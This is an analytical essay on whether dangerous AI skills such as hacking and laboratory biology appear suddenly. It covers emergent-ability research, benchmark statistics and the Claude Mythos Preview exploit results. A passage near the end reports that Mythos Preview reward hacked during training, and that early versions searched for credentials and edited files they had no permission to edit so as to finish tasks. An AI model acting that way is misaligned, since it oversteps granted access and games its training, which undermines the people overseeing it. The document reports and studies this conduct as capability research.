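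Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, make a related distinction between capability and intelligence. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it can't find an analogy between two of its functions or modify one to solve a new kind of problem. A good mathematician may be poor at arithmetic and still do "more with less". Physicists, for example, use a single idea, the inverse square law, for gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues concluded that language models had so far shown capability, but that their intelligence, in the mathematician's sense, remained unproven.

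Chollet also designed the ARC-AGI series, which tests skill acquisition. The latest test, ARC-AGI-3, was released in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error, and scores higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best leading model scored 0.50% when the test was released. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in September with the same standard software around the model as its competitors. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

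Within six months, scores had risen too far for the March score to support the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar tasks. The rise is evidence for premise 2, and much better evidence than translation, because the games are new to the model. But it leaves one of Chollet's own questions open, because the test penalizes wasted actions during a game and doesn't count the training that prepared the model to play. A developer could raise the score by building a more efficient learner or by giving the model a lot of practice on similar puzzles, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

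The games also differ from many fields in that every action gets an immediate result and a failed attempt wastes very little time or material. A model that learns well under these conditions might learn hacking well in a simulated computer network. It is less clear what it could do in a field where each attempt takes a week and uses up expensive materials.

### Why benchmark scores rise together

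Models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) usually do well on others, even when the benchmarks test subjects as different as mathematics and general knowledge. To describe this pattern, statisticians look for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences between scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that a single factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among publicly available models on standard benchmarks, and that three factors together accounted for about 97%.

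The research institute Epoch AI uses this regularity for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number. The index assumes that

score = sigmoid(slope × (model capability − benchmark difficulty)).

The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and a hard one has difficulty 3 and slope 2. The formula then predicts these scores:

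| Model capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 95% | 88% |

Epoch starts with the scores, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Because each benchmark gets its own difficulty, Epoch can compare two models that have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged.

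The formula also assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, which isn't true if a benchmark has faulty questions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applies a modified version of the method to about fifteen hacking benchmarks and corrects for this problem. The creators of one benchmark, ExploitGym, estimated that only 60 to 70% of its software flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI counted 65% as full marks.

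Models with the same general capability score can have different strengths. Greg Burnham of Epoch described one such difference in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After the general factor, the next strongest pattern was that some models were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics, while others had the opposite profile. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the clearest case of the first type.

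A strong common factor may only reflect the way developers make models, rather than each skill helping the others. For example, a developer might train three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power on the same mixture of text, including some mathematics and some biology. Even if learning either subject did nothing for the other, the larger models would learn more of both, so their mathematics scores might be 20, 40 and 60 and their biology scores 10, 30 and 50. The scores would be perfectly correlated, but the largest model's biology score would still be 50 if the developer replaced all the mathematics in its training with cookery.

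Someone who only wants to predict scores can often ignore the difference. As long as developers keep training larger models on similar mixtures of data, a model with higher general ability will probably be better at most things, including some dangerous ones. The prediction becomes unreliable when a developer changes the training, for instance by adding a lot of practice in one field. To find out whether that practice would also raise a dangerous skill, researchers have to vary the practice and keep the rest of the training the same.

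### Experiments that change one ingredient

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues tested whether training on computer code improves other skills in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024). They trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, some on text alone and some on text and code. Adding code raised scores on reasoning tasks in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms, so a score of 50 would become about 54. It also raised general knowledge scores by up to 4.2% and made performance on code about 12 times better. Learning carried over from code to other fields, but the effect was much smaller than the effect on code itself.

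Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen got a more mixed result in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024). In one set of experiments they replaced some ordinary text with code, keeping the total amount of training data fixed, and in another they added code without removing any text. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with highly structured answers, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could also make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. Code seems to help with tasks that have a similar structure to code.

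In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied more than 20 publicly available models that do well on mathematics benchmarks. They compared each model's gains in mathematics with its gains in other fields, including science questions, programming, planning and conversation. Some models had also improved in other fields, but others had not.

That comparison can't explain the difference, because the models' developers had used different data and methods. So Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B, further on mathematics alone, in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the gains carried over well to other fields. With fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model often lost some of its existing abilities. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did. Two models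 can therefore have similar mathematics scores even if learning mathematics made one better at other things and the other worse.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues extended the comparison to six fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained with reinforcement learning in other fields. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they practiced on those tasks directly. The researchers connect this to the pre-training data, which contains much more mathematics, code and science than material from the other three fields. Reinforcement learning in one field may therefore draw out skills in another that the model already learned in pre-training. If so, it can't supply a skill that the pre-training text never covered.

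This matches the grammar experiments, in which GPT-4o mini got better at applying French rules but carried little of the improvement over to Latin. All of these experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may transfer more. So far the evidence supports a weaker version of premise 2. Language models carry learning across fields, but how much depends on the training method, how similar the fields are and how much the model has already read about the second one.

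### Programming, hacking and laboratory work

Premise 3 is much more plausible for hacking than for laboratory biology, because much of hacking consists of ordinary programming skills. A person who attacks a program has to read code, work out how it handles unusual input, write code in response and find out why the first attempt failed. One of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index tests whether models can turn English instructions into computer commands, which is a routine programming task. Training in programming therefore covers most of the skills that hacking requires, and a model doesn't need to transfer them from a distant field.

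Hacking also provides fast and reliable feedback. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known software flaws, the model has to write input that crashes the faulty program but not the repaired version. A computer can check thousands of attempts without human help, and a developer could use the same check as a reward in reinforcement learning. A company would train a model the same way to test its own software for flaws.

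Progress in one part of hacking doesn't guarantee equal progress in another. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps, and for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large advance only in exploiting flaws.

Models can learn a lot of biology from text, and general skill at reading papers, comparing methods and spotting errors probably helps with planning an experiment. Laboratory work is harder to learn this way because cells can take days to grow and an experiment can fail for reasons that nobody recorded. Better mathematics or programming can't make up for missing observations. The evidence from code and mathematics suggests that a model should improve most in the parts of biology that resemble what it has already read, and that a high score on written questions will tend to overstate how much it could help somebody in the laboratory.

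A future system might collect the missing observations itself. Pope, who rejects the argument from evolution, names this as one of two ways AI abilities could still increase rapidly, the other being AI that speeds up AI research. His example is an AI that sets up a fast cycle of gathering and analyzing new biological data to get better at bioengineering. It would need laboratory equipment or people willing to run the experiments, while an AI learning to hack in a simulated network would need neither.

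## Why a skill can appear suddenly during training or scaling

According to premise 4, dangerous skills will come without warning. This is most plausible for skills that go from near zero to high in one small step of training or scaling, because developers can extrapolate the trend when a skill improves steadily from one model to the next. Researchers have reported many such jumps since 2022. Some come from how they scored their tests, and others from changes inside the network.

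### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, made "emergent" the usual word for such jumps. They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plotted published test scores for several families of models against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For an emergent ability, the curve stays at the level of random guessing until some amount of compute, then rises well above it. They argued that no one could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the flat part of the curve.

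On a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero while training compute grew by several factors of ten, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Another jump resembles Harris and Raskin's story about a model that began to answer questions in Persian. It required PaLM's training text as well as 62 billion parameters, so size wasn't the only cause.

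Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, shows how flat scores across model sizes can mislead experts. Given one example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its basic design was at fault. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept GPT-3's one-directional design and scored above chance once it was scaled to 540 billion parameters.

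Techniques for improving a model's performance may also start to work only in larger models. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but improved a much larger one. A developer who had tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it. But other researchers soon got a similar improvement in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. The size needed for an ability can also change. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks that LaMDA and GPT-3, each more than twice its size, had failed, possibly because PaLM had better training text.

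These curves have few points. For three-digit addition, Krakauer and colleagues cite scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The last model is more than 13 times as large as the one before it. Scores for models with 30, 60 and 100 billion parameters might have shown a steady rise between 8% and 80%.

### The objection that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps

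*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many researchers, more than 92% appeared under one of two scoring rules. The first gives full marks if the whole answer exactly matches the correct one and no marks otherwise. The second, for multiple-choice questions, gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. Under the second rule, a model's score would go from 0 to 100% if the probability it assigned to the right option rose from 49% to 51% on every two-choice question.

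To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models of several sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. As the models grew, the exact-match score jumped on the longer answers, but the number of digit changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer fell steadily. With many more test questions, even the exact-match score no longer seemed to jump, because the small models got a few answers right, more than they would have by chance.

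They also produced an apparent jump in a task where nobody had reported one. They trained small networks to compress and reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted an image as reproduced only if its error was below a cutoff, the larger networks seemed to have gained the ability suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had already written that exact-match scoring may disguise gradual gains. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was improving even in models that still scored at chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because the jumps also occurred in classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably reply that classification scores are all-or-nothing too. When they scored LaMDA by the probability it gave to the right option, its jumps on such tasks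 disappeared.

People have since overstated this result. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and according to CSET, the US House science committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had debunked Wei's paper. In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues more cautiously conclude that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

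### The arithmetic of a 32-step task

All-or-nothing scoring has its largest effect on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more or less likely. Then

chance of completing the task = (chance of success at each step)³².

| Success at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 32 right |
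|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 30.4 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 31.4 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 72% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a tenth, while the chance of completing the task rises about fifteenfold. The size of the test also matters. At an accuracy of 0.80, the model completes the task about once in 1,260 attempts, so a tester who ran it 100 times would probably see no successes and might conclude that the model lacked the skill.

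A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. An attacker who gets 30 of 32 steps right may still be locked out of the network. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that Jason Wei defended the original findings on similar grounds, arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. CSET also points out that nearly finishing a task makes a model only slightly more useful than failing at it completely. If two successive models get 90% and 98% of the steps right, the second is much more dangerous, even though it is only slightly better at each step.

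The smooth measurements are still useful, because a developer who had tracked success at each step could have predicted the jump. But it is hard to know what to track. CSET notes that researchers devised the smooth scores for arithmetic after they had seen the jumps. Arithmetic also divides neatly into digits, while nobody has an equally obvious way to give partial credit for a plan to make a biological weapon. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that these abilities remain unpredictable in that sense, because Schaeffer's paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which scores will jump.

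Partial credit is also the better measure of danger when a person works with the model. If a model gets 30 of 32 steps right and a skilled user can do the other two, the user may succeed long before the model could alone. The danger from skilled users can therefore grow gradually while the danger from the model acting alone still looks close to zero.

### What the independence assumption hides

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula simplifies by treating mistakes as independent and the error rate as constant. It still matched the GPT-3 results fairly well, but on other tasks these assumptions could make a large difference.

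Mistakes may cluster, for example because a model either understands a problem or doesn't. In an extreme case, a model gets every step right in 95% of its attempts and every step wrong in the rest. Its average success per step and its chance of completing the task are then both 95%, whereas the formula would have given 19% for the task. In cases like this, overall success closely follows success per step, and the jump disappears.

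A single hard step has the opposite effect. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of succeeding at each of 31 steps and a 0.10 chance at the remaining one. It completes the task only 7% of the time, compared with 29% if every step had the same average chance of about 0.96. If its chance at the hard step then improves to 0.90, the completion rate rises to 66%, although the average per step barely changes. A developer who tracks the average would miss this. Whether the skill appears gradually or suddenly depends on how that one step improves. In laboratory biology, the hard step could be a hands-on technique that nobody has written down.

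The formula also leaves out self-correction. Suppose a model has a 0.90 chance of success at each step, but can detect a failure and retry once with the same chance of success. Its overall chance at each step rises to 0.99, and the completion rate for the whole task rises from 3% to 72%. Learning to detect mistakes could therefore cause a large jump in what a model can finish, even if its first attempts at each step get no better. This would help more in hacking than in laboratory work, where failures take more time and money.

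### Skills that switch on inside the network

A network can learn something abruptly, regardless of how it is scored. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that studies still report jumps even for one-step predictions and continuous scores. More recent work has traced some of these jumps to attention, a part of the network.

An attention head is a part of the network that, at each token, assigns weights to the earlier tokens and takes in information from them in proportion to those weights. The set of weights is the head's attention pattern, and training determines which tokens get large weights.

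In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for when models acquire four simple skills. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that began from different random parameters. In one task, the prompt counted from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. The other tasks were finishing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something.

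All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the counting task, but some of the smaller models never did. Among models of the same size, the skill appeared at very different points in training, though larger models tended to learn it earlier. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Most checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, which is less than 1% of the run. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump, because a probability gives partial credit. Some early progress can still be hard to see on a graph of probabilities, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% looks almost flat.

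The jump coincided with new attention patterns. In the counting task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the part of the earlier sequence that the model had to copy. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers ran the prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded the heads' attention weights. They then put those weights into the checkpoint just before the jump, without changing its parameters. Patterns from 16 heads restored most of the missing performance, which means the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information but had not yet learned to attend to it.

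This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck just before the jump. It doesn't establish that everything else had been ready for a long time, because the two checkpoints were adjacent. The researchers also picked the 16 heads by how much each helped on the prompt, so they were bound to find some improvement.

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial task that does have one. The model saw 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on three of the original bits, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. Looking at only two of the right three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to make the answer 0 or 1, so a model gains very little from being nearly right. Its loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply each time it found the right bits for one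 of the outputs. When the researchers pushed its attention toward the right bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

The task was harder when there were more possible places to look. With 8 bits, the models learned every version of the task, however many bits each output depended on. With 32 bits, they still failed almost every version after 10,000 steps. Adding attention heads helped, and the researchers suggest this is because each head searches separately. If so, this could help explain why larger language models acquire skills earlier and more reliably.

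An earlier finding fits this account. Chen and colleagues studied BERT, an older Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. As Baherwani and colleagues describe the work, BERT learned abruptly when particular attention heads picked up syntax, the grammatical relations between the words in a sentence. Nobody had programmed these relations into BERT, so this sudden skill was also untargeted.

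The other finding concerns how models use earlier text in the prompt. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, earlier text reduced the models' loss by less than 0.15. Afterwards it reduced the loss by about 0.4, which means that seeing the earlier text made the right token about one and a half times as likely on average. The change coincided with the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it last time. If the same change came at the same point in PaLM's training, it was over within the first 1% of the run.

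### The same recipe with a different random start

Developers usually train one large model at each size because each run is expensive. They can't tell from a single run whether a skill appeared because the model was large enough or by chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated training many times with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters.

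In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and one that had not. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once the successful group became the larger one. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably see a jump too.

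A skill can seem to appear suddenly even when the chance of learning it rises gradually with model size. Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill in training is 10%, 30%, 70% and 95% at four successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has about a 78% chance of seeing a single clean switch from failure to success, and the size at which it happens depends partly on luck.

Zhao and colleagues did find some real thresholds. Models with a single layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and with three layers a group of successful models appeared at once. But this minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So when researchers first see a skill in a very large model, a smaller one may also have been able to learn it but happened not to.

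They got a similar split with a real language model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, 80 times with different seeds, and continued training each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy scored near zero on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding test. When they made up 10%, some copies stayed near zero while others scored 25%, the score for guessing among four options, or more. When they made up more than 20%, all copies scored about 25% or higher. The split mostly reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, so it is weaker evidence about subject knowledge than the test's name might suggest. Still, the two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of correct answers, which is hard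 to reconcile with the view that continuous scores make jumps disappear.

In a third experiment, on English grammar, the models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fit two rules, one based on the structure of the sentence and the other only on the order of its words. On new sentences where the rules give different answers, the smallest models, with three layers, mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

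This means that testing one model for a dangerous skill may not reliably show whether another model made in the same way has it. If a developer retrains a model with a few changes and it gains a skill, the changes may not be the cause.

### Smooth loss and sudden skills

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though some skills seem to appear suddenly. To explain this, Michaud and colleagues, as summarized by Baherwani and colleagues, proposed that a language model may learn a very large number of separate skills, each in a small jump, and that the sum of these jumps looks like a smooth curve. For example, if a model learns 10,000 skills and each lowers the loss by 0.0002, together they lower it by 2, but nobody would notice any one of them on a graph.

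If this is right, a developer could predict the next model's loss very accurately without knowing when it will learn a particular skill. Some tasks might also require several of these small skills at once, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain that a larger network is more likely to have them all. Such a task would become possible when the model learned the last missing skill, even if it had learned the others long before.

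The evidence for this view is still limited. Michaud and colleagues identified continuing a numbered list as one such skill in Pythia, and Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that the models learn it abruptly. In the random-bits task, the loss on each output also fell in a separate sudden drop. But these are simple skills, and nobody has shown that a complicated one such as hacking divides into separate pieces in the same way.

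In 2024, Du and colleagues argued that a model's pre-training loss is a better guide to its skills than its size is. As Kendiukhov describes their view, a model does no better than chance on a difficult task until its loss has fallen far enough. A small model trained on a lot of text might gain a skill at the same loss as a large model trained on less. Wei and colleagues had already plotted scores on a broad knowledge test against perplexity, a measure calculated directly from loss. The curves looked much like the ones for compute, because perplexity and compute were closely related in the two model families they used.

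If an abrupt skill has a loss threshold, researchers who know the threshold could anticipate the skill more easily, since they can predict loss fairly well. But the obvious way to find the threshold is to train a model that crosses it, and if the skill is dangerous, that model would already have it. Loss is also hard to compare between models trained on different text, and a developer can lower it by improving predictions unrelated to the skill.

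The results on random starts also count against a strict threshold. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth group, while their losses on the multiple-choice questions fell into separate clusters. Overall loss might still indicate roughly when a skill becomes likely, but it didn't determine which copies had learned to answer the questions.

### From small models to the largest ones

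Most of the direct evidence for jumps inside networks comes from models that are tiny by current standards. PaLM had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied. They say it is an open question whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated skills. Their tasks required only a single-token answer, while breaking into a computer network can take hundreds of actions.

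There is reason to expect some of it to carry over to the largest language models, which also use attention and learn by predicting text. They presumably face the same difficulty in finding which earlier tokens matter. In the artificial tasks, this difficulty grew with the length of the text, and models that work on long tasks have to find relevant details in very long texts. Larger models learn simple skills more reliably, so differences between random starts may no longer matter for counting or grammar. Those differences could still matter for skills barely within a new model's reach, but testing this would require several training runs at a size where even one is very expensive.

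A complicated skill may appear to improve more smoothly than its parts. Baherwani and colleagues found that even within the counting task, a model learned different prompts at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any one. Benchmarks for the largest models average over many tasks, and their scores could rise steadily even if the model went suddenly from failure to success on each task. The Klingon and Quenya curves in *ConlangBench* also became steep only after a slow start, but they came from deliberate fine-tuning, which gave a reason to expect improvement. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train a particular skill have a similar reason to expect it to improve.

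Whether a skill seems to appear suddenly also depends on how often people test for it. A skill that emerges within 1,000 training steps mid-training looks abrupt to a researcher who compares checkpoints, but the finished model already has it when the developer runs tests before release. A skill that improves smoothly throughout training can surprise people more if they last tested a much smaller model. If the success rate on each step of a 32-step task rises from 0.90 to 0.98 between those two tests, the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it about half the time.

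## Did dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology arrive unexpectedly?

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better at hacking than any it had made before, and said it had not trained the model for this. After hearing about PaLM's Bengali, people feared that a general-purpose language model would gain a dangerous skill its makers did not aim for, and Mythos Preview is the closest real case so far. Biology, the other standard example, has gone differently.

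### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests the model, when told to, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw it found, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

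Mythos Preview improved most over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, the models attacked about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst failure they could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

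Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document the company publishes about a model's abilities and risks, reports that almost all of the 181 successful attempts used the same two flaws, even when they had started from a different one. Anthropic then removed those two flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The increase from one flaw to four is a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the increase from 2 successes to 181, because a model that has worked out how to exploit a flaw will often succeed again on the next attempt.

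### Whether anyone trained it to hack

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the hacking skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws. This explanation is plausible because hacking consists mostly of ordinary programming skills, which AI companies train for deliberately.

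The word "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt. The system card describes the training data only as information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It mentions "substantial" post-training but doesn't list the tasks the model was trained on.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks with reinforcement learning. This is speculation by people outside the company, but it is plausible. A computer can check whether an exploit worked, there is a lot of open-source software to practice on, and Anthropic already had security tests that it could have turned into training tasks. Direct training would also explain why the model improved so much more at hacking than at most other things.

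A model can also get unintended practice at hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic saw some of this while training Mythos Preview. When its staff later used early versions, the model occasionally searched for credentials or edited files it had no permission to edit so that it could finish a task. If training had rewarded similar shortcuts, the model would have practiced getting around restrictions, and the resulting skill would still count as untargeted because nobody designed the training to produce it. It is hard to know how much a model could learn this way. It might become more willing to break rules without getting better at it, and the restrictions in a training environment are far less varied than those in the world's software.

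Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the list of post-training tasks, or by training two otherwise identical models, one with security tasks and one without. It could also test checkpoints from the original run. If the model's hacking and programming skills improved together before it had practiced any security task, general improvement would be the better explanation.

The closest thing to such an experiment is a comparison of later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as general-purpose and "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately withheld such training, as it had with the earlier Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, succeeded Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave all three models the same tests.

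| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source projects: targets where it gained full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

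Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had withheld security training from both. This is good evidence that a model can get much better at exploiting flaws through general improvement, as Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview did.

The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The two models found flaws in almost the same share of the open-source targets, but Mythos 5 gained full control of three times as many. Special practice at writing exploits would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in general ability, if finding flaws is the easier task and both models are near the limit of what the test measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes the model's training in the same general terms as the one for Mythos Preview and doesn't mention security tasks. Anthropic presumably withheld security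 training from the Opus models because it expected such training to make a difference, but that doesn't show what training the Mythos models received.

Opus 5 may also have had more security training than it seems. Its training data included text generated by other models, which Anthropic doesn't name. If one of them was a Mythos model, Opus 5 could have learned some of its hacking skills from that model's text.

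Anthropic's account is therefore probably at least partly right. But even if it is entirely right, Mythos Preview's hacking was untargeted in much the same way as PaLM's Bengali, because the training included a lot of closely related material.

### How big the jump was

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the rise in its hacking index since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of this trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its score in April was one the line would have reached around November. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from about the same time, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

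These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some outside testers had used an earlier checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, so some people concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. Both were versions of the same model, so its hacking improved considerably in a fairly short time.

On the index, Mythos Preview was well ahead of a trend that was already rising quickly. On single benchmarks, its ability looks much more like one that appeared without warning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview gained complete control of V8 through 21 of them, while none of the other models did so through any, using the same software and number of steps. On the 898 flaws in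 ExploitGym, with two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 separate goals on the way to complete control. Every model could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onward made some progress after that. Only Mythos Preview could then reliably get past a security barrier inside V8 that is meant to contain the damage. Much of the jump therefore came from one hard step, and an average over all the steps would largely have hidden this.

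All-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement between later Anthropic models look much larger. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of goals reached on ExploitBench nearly doubled, from 5.56 to 10.14, while the number of complete exploits rose almost fiftyfold. In the Firefox test, the share of attempts with at least partial success rose from 68.8% to 87.2%, while the share with a working exploit rose from 8.8% to 52.4%.

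Another test showed no jump. Cheng and colleagues had models attack simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Thieves had robbed the real contracts after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read about the thefts. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next best model. The sums taken by Anthropic's models had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview continued this trend. But with only 12 contracts, one or two large ones can change the total a lot.

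### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Most hacking benchmarks test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many in a row. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a multi-step test called The Last Ones. AISI built a simulated company network in which taking full control requires 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

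Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. An early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

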